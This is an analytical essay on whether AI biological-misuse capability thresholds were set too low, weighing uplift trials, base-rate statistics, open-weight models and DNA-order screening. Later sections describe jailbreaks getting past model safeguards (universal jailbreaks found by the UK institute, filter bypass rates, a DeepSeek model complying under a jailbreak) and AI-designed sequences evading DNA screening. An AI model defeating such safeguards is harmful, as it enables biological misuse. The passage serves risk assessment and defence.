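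Calendar time may also be the wrong unit. Kalra and Paddock count miles because a car could crash on any mile it drives, while time spent parked shows nothing about how safely it drives. For AI misuse the matching unit is the attempt, which Murray and colleagues count by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year. A period without harm is evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds only if people have made attempts.

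The rule of three works for attempts just as it does for years. If 300 people had seriously tried to make a weapon with a model's help and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt would be below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If three had tried and failed, it could still be as high as 63%. If nobody had tried, even a 100% chance of success would be consistent with the record. Asking a chatbot about cooking or homework doesn't count as an attempt, so a company's total number of users is not the relevant figure. Whether 18 months is a long test or hardly a test at all depends on how many people make serious attempts, which is a separate question.

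An event could also go unrecognised. Observers would notice an attack with mass casualties, but investigators might not discover that a model had helped the attacker. If they traced the model's role in only half of such cases, 18 months without a known case would rule out only rates above four a year, rather than above two.

### Rare disasters that dominate the total

The number of incidents is a poor guide to expected harm if a few events cause most of it. Suppose AI misuse caused ten incidents a year with ten deaths each, and also carried a 1% yearly chance of an incident that killed a million people. The small incidents would cause 100 deaths a year, and the large one would cause 10,000 a year on average. An estimate based on the death toll of a typical year would leave out about 99% of expected deaths.

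Wars have this pattern. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested two of Lewis Fry Richardson's ideas against the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and both fitted the data. The first is that wars begin at a constant average rate, which is the assumption behind exp(−rT). The second is that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

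Averages are misleading under a power law like the one Clauset found for wars. He imagines American heights following such a law while keeping their real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of them would pass one tiny person after another and might conclude that everyone was tiny, until they met a giant and had to revise their estimate.

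The long peace since the Second World War is therefore hard to interpret. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate appears to have halved, and many scholars have looked for the cause.

Clauset tested whether chance alone could produce the same pattern. He simulated histories in which the 95 wars began in their actual years but had sizes drawn at random from the historical sizes, so the risk of a large war never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars would continue at the slower postwar pace. The postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 years before it was statistically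 distinguishable from luck at the conventional 95% level. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

Before 1940, a large war in this record began about every six years. The epidemics in the experts' forecasts would occur about once every 67 years at a risk of 1.5% a year. If it takes more than 150 years to confirm that the rate of large wars has halved, 18 months cannot show much about the rate of epidemics.

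Clauset leaves open whether the peace is real. With so few large wars, the test is weak, and he writes that it can rule out only a dramatic change in the underlying risk. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the wait for a clear answer at 100 to 140 years, and added that a model with more information, such as where wars were fought, by whom and why, might shorten it. For AI, the equivalent information would be who tried to misuse a model, what they asked for and where they failed. One well-documented attempt could be more informative than several years without harm.

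However, the number of small events is not always a guide to the frequency of large ones. The power law fits only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and Clauset suggests that smaller wars may arise through different processes. Frauds and data thefts carried out with AI may likewise have little in common with an engineered epidemic. If so, nobody could calculate the frequency of such epidemics from the number of frauds and thefts.

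### Catastrophes that would leave no witnesses

A further objection applies only to events that would kill everyone. Nobody would survive to record such an event, so every observer finds a past without one, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on historical frequencies therefore systematically underestimate such dangers.

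In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 50% chance of no eruption, so the overall chance of survival is 55%. Survivors would find eruptions in about 5 out of every 55 periods, or one in 11, although the true chance was one in two. The record seems to understate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

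Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation assumes a known level of danger and works out what survivors would see. Real people have to infer the danger from what they see, including the fact that they survived. In the example, humanity would have only about a 0.25% chance of lasting ten periods, so a long history is strong evidence against such a high rate of eruptions. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels out the bias in what survivors see, so the frequency in the record is a good estimate of the true one.

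Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian who studies the Earth's geological record. Because volcanoes on Earth cannot kill the Martian, the Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, and so should estimate the danger in the ordinary way. A person on Earth has the same geological evidence and differs only in knowing that they are the human and not the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why that knowledge should change the estimate.

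The disagreement makes a large difference over long periods. Thomas discusses work by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the same formula, exp(−rT), to estimate the natural risk of human extinction. If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, its survival favours a yearly risk of one in 100 million over a risk of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. They worried that this evidence might be worthless, because a species may need a very long time to produce members who can study its past, and those members would find a long history whatever the risk. Thomas answers that reaching that stage is evidence of low risk, and that counting this evidence brings the ratio back to a million to one.

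The reply depends on the principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute this principle, but thinks that without it, ordinary reasoning about coins and dice would depend on bizarre speculation about who one might have been.

The quiet period since AI thresholds were met still counts as evidence. Billions of people would survive an event that barely met OpenAI's definition of severe harm, or an epidemic of the size the experts considered, and they would know about it, but no one has observed such harm.

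The objection does apply to human extinction caused by AI, but over 18 months it makes almost no difference who is right. On Thomas's view, 18 months of survival favour no risk over a yearly extinction risk of 1% by a ratio of 1.015 to 1. If survival is not evidence at all, the ratio is exactly 1.

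## Tests of whether measured capability becomes real-world ability

Researchers can test whether a threshold was too low without waiting for an attack. They can give some inexperienced people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same laboratory work, and count how many finish it. If the model hardly helps, a developer that acted on the model's test scores acted too early, regardless of what attackers have done since. In the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in the summer of 2025, participants could use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections about a month earlier.

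### The test scores that developers acted on

Much of the concern about biology began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to compare models with people. One widely used benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio built to measure practical skill. In a typical question, an experiment has gone wrong, and the person answering has to work out why and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%.

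Low scores are normal because respondents must pick out every correct statement from a set of four to ten. Random guessing would get the whole set right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

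*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone, and 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did longer computing tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across all eight benchmarks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four, and accuracy rose from roughly 5% to just over 17%.

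Models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. On one long task, the AI group had no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the right literature rather than find it. Some of the uplift on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding information faster.

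Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) write in their RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that certain models' scores on such tests led developers to adopt higher levels of protection. Anthropic also ran its own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in those trials contributed to the ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4, though earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. All of this evidence came from people answering questions or writing plans.

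### The objection to relying on knowledge

Critics had questioned whether a model's knowledge translates into real danger before any developer activated these safeguards. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a series of steps. Someone must form the intention and the idea, obtain the biological data, turn it into something alive, grow and test it, and then release it. Information helps mainly with the early steps, while the later ones require equipment, materials and laboratory skill. The paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

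Peppin and colleagues found only four published studies of how much language models help would-be attackers gather information and plan. One, with about a dozen students, had no comparison group. RAND researchers scored attack plans written by 45 people, and OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology. Neither team found a statistically significant benefit from AI over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and that nobody had studied how better information affects the later steps of an attack.

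Their criticism of the methods has held up better than their conclusion. A small study can miss a real effect, and the models in those studies were far weaker than the ones that later triggered safeguards. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and so have an interest in the answer. But people who take the danger more seriously make the same point about the chain. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. She says testing the whole pathway is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

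The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also presents Beam's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of relevant knowledge, and states that the score does not measure the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied one of those later links directly. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

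Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Partway through, the group also got access to GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

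Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which stopped them from choosing a more flattering one later. The measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
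| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks is well within what chance would produce. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also finished it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group reached each step except one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the pattern as a positive trend.

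Because so few people finished, the researchers also made an unplanned estimate by pooling the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and personal skill. Their best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Under the model, there is about a one in seven chance that the figure is below 1, meaning that AI lowered the chance of success. Estimates devised after the fact deserve less trust than preregistered ones, though this one uses much more of the data.

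The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect at the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a detected effect is therefore strong evidence against a very large uplift but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

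Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone. Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices could do it. Their success is a reason for concern about laboratory biology in general, but it also means that an AI threshold can mark less of the danger, since such a threshold concerns what a model adds.

### Why most of the participants failed

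The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Several results fit it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

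A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the participants' failures to the models. It reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The analysis focused on a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the bench.

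The notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, 27 of the 60 who had requested anything were using wrong materials, and four more had chosen a wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given bad advice on a question they should have been able to answer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

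The 41% is an upper estimate, as they acknowledge, since people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly were probably also the more capable participants, yet 17 of those 29 still failed, so the manual work remained an obstacle. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test and has a stake in showing that such tests matter. Still, the notebooks are a better record of what people did than their requests for materials, and the correction changes what the trial means, because if bad advice caused a large share of the failures, better models could prevent those failures.

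Bad advice and inexperience can also make each other worse. Joe Torres, another senior researcher on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, said in the same article that people who need a model's help cannot tell when it is misleading them. An expert would catch many of the errors that stopped the novices. If undetected errors are the main obstacle, a more accurate model helps novices in particular, because they have fewer errors to miss.

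Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks and learn to run a whole procedure correctly in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They contend that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students acquire every year.

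The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye. But only about 6% of all participants completed the whole core sequence. The trial's eight weeks are at the short end of the time Jia and colleagues allow for learning to run a procedure, and a determined attacker could take longer. Their claim about the simplest route is harder to assess, since nobody can responsibly publish the details that would prove it.

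### Newer models, agents and experts

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and findings about language models can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited claims, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They judged that 44% of the claims no longer held and that another 34% had weakened considerably. Most of the claims that no longer held described errors that newer models don't make, such as inventing references. The invented genetic sequences that misled participants in the trial look like the same sort of error. Poor lab technique seems to be a different problem, which a better model changes only indirectly.

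Benchmarks do not show how far uplift has grown since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship, released in November, as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump. But models had already far outscored experts, so a few more points would be little evidence of what a beginner could do with a model.

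AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, may matter more than higher scores. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on choosing and running biology software that normally requires expertise. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a program for a stated function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The models could carry out basic operations with two programs, though not reliably. Such agents could let untrained people use this software to make designs, but those people would still have to do all the laboratory work.

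Two projects have connected AI to laboratory work. OpenAI had a model propose changes to laboratory procedures in a repeated cycle, with fixed instructions and no human guidance, and obtained improvements. Researchers in Shanghai built a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments from a plain-language request and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built, stocked and occasionally repaired this laboratory, that its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals, and that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous. Automation might eventually replace the hands-on skill that novices lack, but at present only for someone with access to such a laboratory.

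The trial also left out experts. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more than novices. Anthropic found that people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology with its models than with the internet alone. All of those plans still contained errors that would have made them fail, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. The Hindustan Times also reported a lack of good data on whether AI helps biologists or people skilled at using AI more. A trial with dangerous organisms would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers will have to keep inferring from trials with harmless ones.

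A trial with only novices is the right test of OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1, which both describe help for people with little expertise. Such a trial is a poor guide to the total risk, because a trained biologist who gains a little from AI may be more dangerous than a beginner who gains a lot.

### How strongly the trial supports "set too low"

The likelihood ratio allows a direct comparison between the trial and a year without harm. In the trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. With each hypothesis given the baseline success rate that best fits the results, this outcome is about 2.6 times as probable if AI had no effect as if it doubled a novice's chance of success. The ratio is about 7 for a tripling and nearly 40 for a fivefold increase.

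By comparison, one year without a major epidemic favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only 1.012 to 1, and it would take about 300 such years to reach 40 to 1. A fivefold uplift would raise the risk fivefold if novices carried out all the attacks and their number stayed the same. On that generous assumption, the trial's best estimate of a 1.4-fold uplift would raise a yearly risk of 0.3% to 0.42%.

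The trial is much more informative than a year without harm because Hong and colleagues knew that people were trying. They watched 153 novices attempt the work, 76 of them without AI, and recorded where each one stopped. In a year without harm, nobody knows how many people tried, and nobody can observe what would have happened that year without AI. Neither safeguards nor a lack of motive can explain the trial's result, because the researchers had switched off the classifiers and paid participants to succeed.

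The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores in mid-2025 overstated how much novices could do with the models tested. This suggests that the benchmarks were a poor proxy and that better tests are needed, but it doesn't require changing the wording of the capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and there is no agreement on whether a factor of 1.4 is meaningful. The result also doesn't show that precautionary activation was a mistake, because Hong and colleagues published it nine months after the first activation. Even with those results, a developer could have ruled out a very large effect for novices using that summer's models, but not a doubling.

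Active Site's first trial is much weaker evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged in September 2026 to have CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than Claude Opus 4, and the transcript analysis gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more. Active Site had scheduled a second trial for later in 2026. A repeat with current models would provide direct evidence about the September finding if it had enough participants, or enough time, for more than a handful to finish.

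## Whether safeguards explain the absence of harm

The AI companies switched off their safety filters for the Active Site trial, but the filters stayed on for almost everyone else. A defender of the thresholds can therefore argue that there has been no harm since May 2025 because the safeguards worked. People often call this argument the "prevention paradox", although that term properly refers to a different idea. The argument needs more support than it usually gets.

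### Three ideas under one name

In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which most cases of a disease may come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. Older mothers are more likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, for example, but younger women have most of the affected babies. If a million women each have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 20,000 women each have a risk of 1 in 100, the first group will have about 1,000 affected babies and the second about 200. A programme that looked only at the second group would miss five cases in six. Rose was writing about where to direct prevention for a disease already assumed to exist.

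The preparedness paradox is the mistake of judging a danger to have been small because preparation kept the damage small. For example, people who live behind a levee may come to think their land is safe from floods, and build more houses on it. A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that makes people act in a way that stops it from coming true. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, the people repent, and the city survives. The preparedness paradox can occur without a prediction, and a self-defeating prophecy doesn't lead to it if people remember why the disaster didn't come.

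Because Germany's hospitals had coped with covid-19, people complained that the country had overreacted. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten called this complaint the "prevention paradox", but he was describing the preparedness paradox. Anyone who uses "prevention paradox" to explain a year without harm from AI is using the phrase in Drosten's sense, not Rose's.

The forum post *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* correctly names the preparedness paradox. It argues that when humanity avoids a disaster, preparation is usually the reason, and that the public fails to see this because it doesn't know what the experts knew beforehand. The weak point is "usually", because if the experts were wrong about the danger, the public is right that preparation didn't prevent a disaster, and better communication would not change that. Calling a case a preparedness paradox assumes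 that preparation kept the damage small, which is the point in dispute.

### The year-2000 problem

The best-known case of this dispute is the Year 2000 problem. Computers that stored only the last two digits of a year would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banking, electricity and transport, and governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the faults. The worldwide cost is commonly estimated at $300 billion or more, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

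Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but some of the faults that remained did harm on a small scale. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome before anyone noticed the error in May.

Sceptics point to places that had prepared little. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States or Britain but had no more disruption, even though some Western governments had brought embassy staff home from Russia because they expected trouble. Many American schools that had not finished their repairs, and many small firms that had not started any, also avoided serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin and others concluded that, for most systems, it would have been much cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed.

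Defenders of the spending answer that countries that did little depended less on computers and ran software that its makers had already repaired for American and British customers. Engineers had also set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and seen some fail, which is direct evidence that the faults existed.

The comparison between countries counts heavily against the strongest warnings, which implied that basic services would collapse in a country that neglected its repairs. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had made any repairs, because repaired software was used across borders. A later error that nobody had prepared for gives some idea. At the start of 2010, a date error in their chips made around 30 million German bank cards unreliable, and the banks needed days to find a way around it. This was a large nuisance but well short of a catastrophe. Thousands of such errors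 on one morning would have been worse, though how much worse is a guess. It seems likely that the repairs prevented substantial damage and that a good part of the money spent on them was unnecessary.

The year-2000 problem was easier to judge than AI for two reasons. Its date was fixed, so everyone knew the outcome within weeks of that date, and engineers could test an unrepaired system beforehand by setting its clock forward. The nearest equivalent for AI is a laboratory trial with the filters off.

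### What a comparison adds

The preparedness paradox shows that a quiet period is compatible with danger, so "nothing happened" does not imply "nothing could have happened". But it gives no reason to believe that the danger existed. Someone selling protection against an imaginary threat would also have a perfect record, and could explain it in the same way. Without a comparison with cases that lacked the safeguards, the paradox could be used to excuse any failed warning.

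The formula for quiet periods makes the point exact. Let b be the harm rate without AI, u the increase that an unprotected model would cause, and s the share of that increase that safeguards prevent. If the danger is real, the chance of T quiet years with safeguards is exp(−(b + (1 − s)u)T). If there is no danger, it is exp(−bT). Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio in favour of "no danger":

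with safeguards: exp((1 − s)uT)

without safeguards: exp(uT)

As s approaches 1, the first ratio approaches 1 however large u is. With perfect safeguards, a real danger and an imaginary one would look the same no matter how many years passed without harm. The second ratio does not contain s, so to tell working safeguards from an absent danger, an observer has to look at cases where people had the capability and the safeguard was missing.

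If safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the increase in harm from AI, one year without them provides as much evidence as ten years with them. For the common harm that AI raises from two events a year to ten, a year with no events favours "no danger" by about 3,000 to 1 without safeguards, but by only about 2 to 1 with them. For the rare epidemics that experts worry about, a year without one is almost as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, with or without safeguards. For these epidemics, cases without safeguards therefore remove a bias but add little evidence.

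The result also assumes that would-be attackers use the unprotected models. If only a fraction f of them do, the exponent in the second ratio shrinks from uT to fuT. If s is nine-tenths, an observer would learn less from a year in which fewer than one in ten would-be attackers used an unprotected model than from a year of ordinary protected use.

The ozone layer is an example of a well-supported claim of successful prevention. Scientists measured the hole over Antarctica before governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, then tracked the chemicals' falling concentration. These measurements can show that commentators who now ask what became of the ozone scare are mistaking successful prevention for a false alarm. There is no comparable measurement for AI-enabled attacks.

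### Open-weight models

The most natural comparison is with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor use, ban an account or withdraw the model, and a user with modest technical skill can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Some models refuse few such requests even before retraining. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. A US agency has some interest in finding American models safer, but the gap is very wide.

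The length of the comparison depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. If the lag behind Claude Opus 4 was in that range, an open model matched it between August 2025 and May 2026. The unprotected period would then have lasted between six and fifteen months by December 2026. By the rule of three, a period that long without a catastrophe rules out only rates above roughly two to six a year.

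Open-weight models may lag closed ones by a different amount in biology than in general ability. In August 2025, before releasing its own open-weight models, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of o3, which OpenAI had classed as below its High level, and was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. By OpenAI's assessment, then, no open-weight model had reached the High biology level by that month, so the open-weight comparison for that level had not begun. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, and that model could then match a closed one on general tests but know much less about pathogens.

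If several more years passed without harm while open models well above the 2025 thresholds circulated freely, it would become hard to argue that refusals and account bans were preventing harm. The remaining explanations would be that the thresholds were too low, that few people want to carry out such attacks, or that attackers had not yet learned to use the models, and this evidence would not show which was correct. If harm did occur, mostly through open models, that would be the clearest evidence that safeguards on closed models matter.

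So far the comparison shows almost nothing about catastrophes. It could show more about fraud and routine hacking, which are common enough to count. But an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no record with a developer, and investigators may miss the model's role, so harm done with open models is the most likely to go uncounted. People who want the most help may also prefer the strongest closed model and try to get past its filters, which would keep f small.

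### The months before safeguards

A second comparison uses any period in which a model had the dangerous ability but its developer had not yet added protections. Developers try to avoid such a period, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took effect with the release of the model that prompted them. One exists only if the developer recognised the ability too late.

OpenAI's o3 is the best candidate. It had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI released it in April 2025, three months before the company first treated a model as High capability in biology. No harm occurred in those months, but none would have been expected so soon. Even if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 30%, the chance of three months without one would be more than 90%. Few novices finished the Active Site trial, which suggests that an attacker who began in April would probably not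 have been ready by July.

The interval was also an imperfect test of whether safeguards prevented harm. OpenAI had released o3 with a monitor that blocked conversations about biological weapons, so the model lacked only the fuller set of protections. And if OpenAI was right that o3 did not reach the threshold, those months provide no evidence about models that did.

Anthropic gives vetted organisations versions of its models with looser restrictions, but these users make a poor third comparison. Anthropic chooses them because they are unlikely to do harm, so their record would be clean whatever the model could do.

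### How well safeguards on models hold

If determined people can regularly get past the safeguards, s is lower than developers hope, and a period without harm is stronger evidence that the danger is small or that few people are trying to cause harm.

Outside testers keep finding ways around models' safeguards. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The effort required to find one had risen sharply. For biological misuse, the Institute's experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

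Anthropic published tests of the filters it was developing before ASL-3. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards. In a public challenge that followed, four of 339 participants got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A person who can try repeatedly may get past safeguards that block most attempts. If attempts were independent, someone with a 4.4% chance each time would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 16 tries. They aren't independent, since a person who lacks the skill may fail every time. A developer that monitors accounts can also ban someone long before the sixteenth try. The effect of safeguards therefore depends as much on monitoring as on the filter. Companies' reports of blocked accounts confirm that some people run into these measures, but don't show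 what those people would have done otherwise.

If testers kept finding leaks for years and harm stayed absent, safeguards would be a less convincing explanation for the lack of harm from skilled and persistent attackers. The inference is much weaker for novices. The biological thresholds concern people with little training, and there is no reason to think they are as good at defeating filters as professionals paid to do it. Testers also risk nothing, whereas an attacker has to consider that the company may report the conversation to the police.

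The expert forecast behind the nine-tenths share did not rely on protection against jailbreaks alone, since it also assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders.

### DNA-order screening

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works no matter where a buyer got advice, including from an open-weight model. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026) calls it the key chokepoint because it happens where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

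Screening is older than the AI thresholds. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without any live virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter, using an invented company name, had a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Suppliers formed consortia to agree on common checks, partly because they feared what a disaster would do to their industry and partly to have a say in any regulation.

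| Date | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Voluntary federal guidance for suppliers of double-stranded DNA |
| October 2023 | Broader voluntary guidance, covering RNA, shorter sequences and machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory |
| 26 April 2025 | Date set for federally funded researchers to start buying only from suppliers that screen |
| 5 May 2025 | An executive order withdraws that requirement and asks for a replacement by August |
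| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement takes full effect |

The withdrawal came nine days after the requirement was due to begin and seventeen days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so nearly the whole period without harm has coincided with a gap in the rules. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the 2024 framework, while the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, announced only that agencies would revise or replace it. As late as October 2026, Ram (2026), a lawyer, wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's stricter second stage was due on the 13th of that month. Epstein and colleagues found researchers unsure which guidelines applied. A rule whose status was this unclear can't explain much of the absence of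 harm.

Voluntary screening of DNA orders might explain the absence of harm. A 2015 study found that most suppliers followed the screening guidance, and according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major ones commonly screened orders by 2024, though smaller ones were inconsistent. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium, although China has no national screening rule. Gammack, who works at a company that sells synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and warns that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

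Tests of the system give mixed results. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders from which a skilled person could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers' consortium called the study misleading, because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The objection is fair, because checking the customer is half of the safeguard and these customers were legitimate. The study therefore doesn't show how the same suppliers would have treated a stranger. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed sequences could evade some screening tools. The team then helped write a fix, and in a second test the tools missed only 3% of the dangerous orders.

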